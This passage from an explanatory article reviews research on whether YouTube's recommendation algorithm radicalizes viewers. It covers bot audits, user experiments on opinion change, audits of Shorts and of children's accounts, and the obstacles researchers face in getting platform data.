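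A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, regardless of how long the far-right history was. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

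The real person's 120 videos came from ordinary YouTube use, recommendations included, so the first bot doesn't show what she would have watched without recommendations. The experiment compares her actual mix of searching, subscribing and clicking with following recommendations alone. If YouTube had led her to like far-right videos in 2017, the formula would count that as her own preference. It therefore measures how the recommender influences someone with a given history, but not how it helped create that history.

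The method also has practical limits. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, the records cover only desktop computers, and scoring whole channels misses differences between their videos.

### Why both results can be true

Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube recommends more videos to partisans that match their existing views, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that its recommendations have a moderating effect on partisans. The two teams compared the recommendations with different baselines.

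Suppose 60 percent of YouTube's recommendations are right-wing videos for someone with a strongly right-wing viewing history, and 20 percent are for someone with a centrist one. Suppose also that the right-wing viewer would watch such videos 80 percent of the time if she chose for herself. Haroon and colleagues vary the viewing history while keeping the rule for clicking on videos the same. In this example they would compare 60 with 20, and they find that recommendations follow the viewer's politics. Hosseinmardi and colleagues use a fixed history and vary whether the viewer or the algorithm chooses the videos. They would compare 60 with 80, and they find that recommendations are milder than the viewer's own choices.

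Haroon and colleagues' own figures fit this account. Their very-right bots had watched only very-right videos, yet a third of the first recommendations on the bots' homepages came from other categories.

The studies also measured different kinds of harm. The average recommendation can move towards the centre even when a few new extremist channels appear, because mainstream videos outweigh them. The same recommender can therefore seem to moderate what a heavy viewer of such channels sees, and may still introduce someone else to one for the first time. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' averages don't rule out such introductions, and Haroon and colleagues' counts don't show that anyone would click.

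### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

Bots have no opinions to change, so Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a site they built to look like YouTube. They report the results in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who compared film recommenders.

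| Study | Subject | Started | People recruited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gun control | June 2021 | 2,583 |
| 2 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,442 |
| 3 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,826 |
| 4 | Minimum wage, fixed sequences | May 2024 | 1,032 |

In the first three studies, participants answered a survey and came back about a week later to watch videos. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side of the issue, and moderates started with one from a side chosen at random. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all, and could skip ahead after 30 seconds. Then they answered the survey again.

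The researchers drew on YouTube's own recommendations but altered the mix. A balanced version offered two videos from each side, while a slanted version offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed.

The slant changed what people watched. Conservatives with slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than those with balanced ones, about the same difference as if they had clicked at random. Slanted recommendations led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 points more often. They added 7.3 minutes of viewing in one group of moderates and cut 4.9 minutes in another. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

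Opinions barely moved. The researchers averaged each participant's answers on an issue into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They compared the two versions for four groups in each of three studies, and only two of the twelve comparisons showed a significant effect. Both were in Study 3, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The abstract's claim of "no detectable polarizing effects" is therefore slightly too strong, but the shifts are small. A change of 0.04 would result if 16 percent of participants moved one step on every five-point question.

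Study 4 tested the rabbit hole hypothesis by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became more extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect. Moderates' views did shift modestly depending on whether they saw liberal or conservative videos, so the survey could detect a change in opinion.

The two versions differed in only one of every four recommendations, and every participant's feed had recommendations. These did not draw on the participant's own history. The researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, so their results concern ordinary policy disputes rather than the conversions to extreme views that critics had in mind.

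### Twenty-three minutes against several years

Liu and colleagues anticipated the objection that their sessions were too short. They reviewed ten years of experiments in the journal PNAS that exposed people to videos, texts or images, and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Many of those studies reported strong effects, so 23 minutes should be enough to detect ordinary persuasion. This is a good reply to anyone who expects one evening of slanted videos to change minds. But the participants watched at most five videos, so the experiments don't test exposure like that of Caleb Cain, who watched nearly 4,000 in 2016.

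Longer experiments have tested something different. Liu and colleagues cite one by Haroon's team that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led them to watch more balanced news, with no detectable effect on their attitudes. This suggests that changing what people watch doesn't easily change their political views, though watching some balanced news isn't comparable to watching extremist videos for a year.

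Short experiments can also miss what an algorithm learns from the people in them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a short-video platform's "sleep reminder" campaign, which was meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75 percent, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign. They suggest that the campaign's videos revealed a demand the recommender hadn't detected, which it then served. Liu and colleagues' recommendations couldn't adapt in this way, so their results would not have shown any harm that develops as a viewer and an algorithm respond to each other, as in the simulations of shifting preferences.

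An average can also hide large effects on a small number of viewers. Suppose one viewer in 200 is susceptible, and slanted recommendations move each of them by 0.4 on the opinion scale, enough to turn a moderate into a near-extremist. The average would rise by only 0.002. The first three studies could reliably detect only effects of 0.02 to 0.04 or more, at least ten times as large. One in 200 of the roughly 247 million Americans who use YouTube regularly would be more than a million people. Researchers quoted in Popular Science also say that even low levels of amplification can do damage across so large an audience.

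Liu and colleagues found no larger effects in subgroups defined by age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but they acknowledge that they could have missed a small vulnerable group. Hosseinmardi and colleagues oversampled heavy viewers of far-right videos, which helps in studying people who already watch such videos but not those about to start.

All three studies also came after YouTube's 2019 change to borderline recommendations, so none tests the earlier system directly. Liu and colleagues partly address this by making recommendations more slanted than YouTube's were at the time. If the old system's problem was that it recommended too many like-minded videos, their results are evidence against large short-term effects. They are much less informative about a system that recommended conspiracy theories.

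### Shorts, children and other countries

Most of this evidence concerns American adults watching ordinary videos. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) audited the short-video feed. The researchers opened 4,542 Shorts in fresh browsers without logging in and scrolled through 50 recommendations from each. They did this three times, watching each video for 3 seconds in one run, 15 seconds in another and up to a minute in the third, and collected 685,842 videos in all.

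About half of the starting videos concerned the South China Sea dispute or Taiwan's 2024 election. Relevance to these subjects fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, however long the bots watched, and entertainment videos took their place. The tone also became more cheerful, but that finding is less reliable because the language model's labels matched human labels 67 percent of the time in tests on emotion, compared with 85 percent on topic.

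This is the opposite of a political rabbit hole. Cakmak and colleagues call it a bias against serious subjects, which is a reasonable concern. But McCann's objection to logged-out audits also applies, since a feed that has no data on a viewer may just offer what is popular.

The evidence about children is more worrying. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) compared accounts registered as 13-year-olds and 18-year-olds. When the accounts only scrolled, the researchers judged 15 percent of the videos on the younger YouTube accounts to be harmful, compared with 8.17 percent on the older ones. When the accounts also searched, the figure for the younger accounts fell to 8 percent.

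The campaign group Tech Transparency Project used a simple version of the paired design. It created accounts for two nine-year-old boys who liked video games. The accounts were identical except that one clicked on YouTube's recommendations and the other ignored them, according to The Star's *YouTube’s recommendations send violent and graphic gun videos to 9-year-olds, study finds* (2023). In Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, the accounts that watched the recommended videos received far more videos about guns and shootings. Accepting recommendations therefore brought more such videos, but how many a real boy would have clicked on is unknown.

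Another campaign group, the CCDH, used accounts posing as teenage girls to search for eating-disorder material. Tubefilter reports that one in nine recommendations in the group's 2026 test was harmful, an improvement on its earlier results. Because the test began with these searches, the figure applies to vulnerable girls who look for such material, not to teenagers in general.

Researchers have also begun to test YouTube outside the United States. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) audits YouTube's French news recommendations during the 2022 presidential campaign. Bots opened the national news page more than 12,000 times and let autoplay choose the next four videos. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) records what YouTube recommends in Kyrgyzstan, using computers there with browsers set to Kyrgyz. Both studies used a new browser session each time, so they too test only what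 new viewers see.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audit results for that app were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date. YouTube changes its models often, so the same caution applies to audits of YouTube.

### The experiment that YouTube could run

The missing experiment would give randomly chosen viewers different recommendations for months and follow both their viewing and their opinions. Companies can easily vary the recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a test in which Netflix changed the mix of recommendations for eight groups of about a million users each, over five weeks.

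Outsiders have to build their own sites, as Liu and colleagues did. *WatchLens* (2026) offers free software with both a feed and a watch page, but it runs on a single server and its developers haven't yet tested it with large numbers of users. Recruiting participants is harder, and Liu and colleagues struggled to find enough even for sessions of under half an hour.

YouTube itself has become harder to study in some ways. Its public data service no longer supplies the recommendations that many early audits relied on, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). The service still offers search, but it is unreliable. In *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) ran the same eleven searches every week for six months and found that most videos from a given period dropped out of the results within 20 to 60 days, although they were still on YouTube.

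European law may give researchers another way to study YouTube's recommender. Since October 29, 2025, rules under the EU's Digital Services Act have let approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms, including data on how their recommenders work, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026, but none had yet obtained any data.
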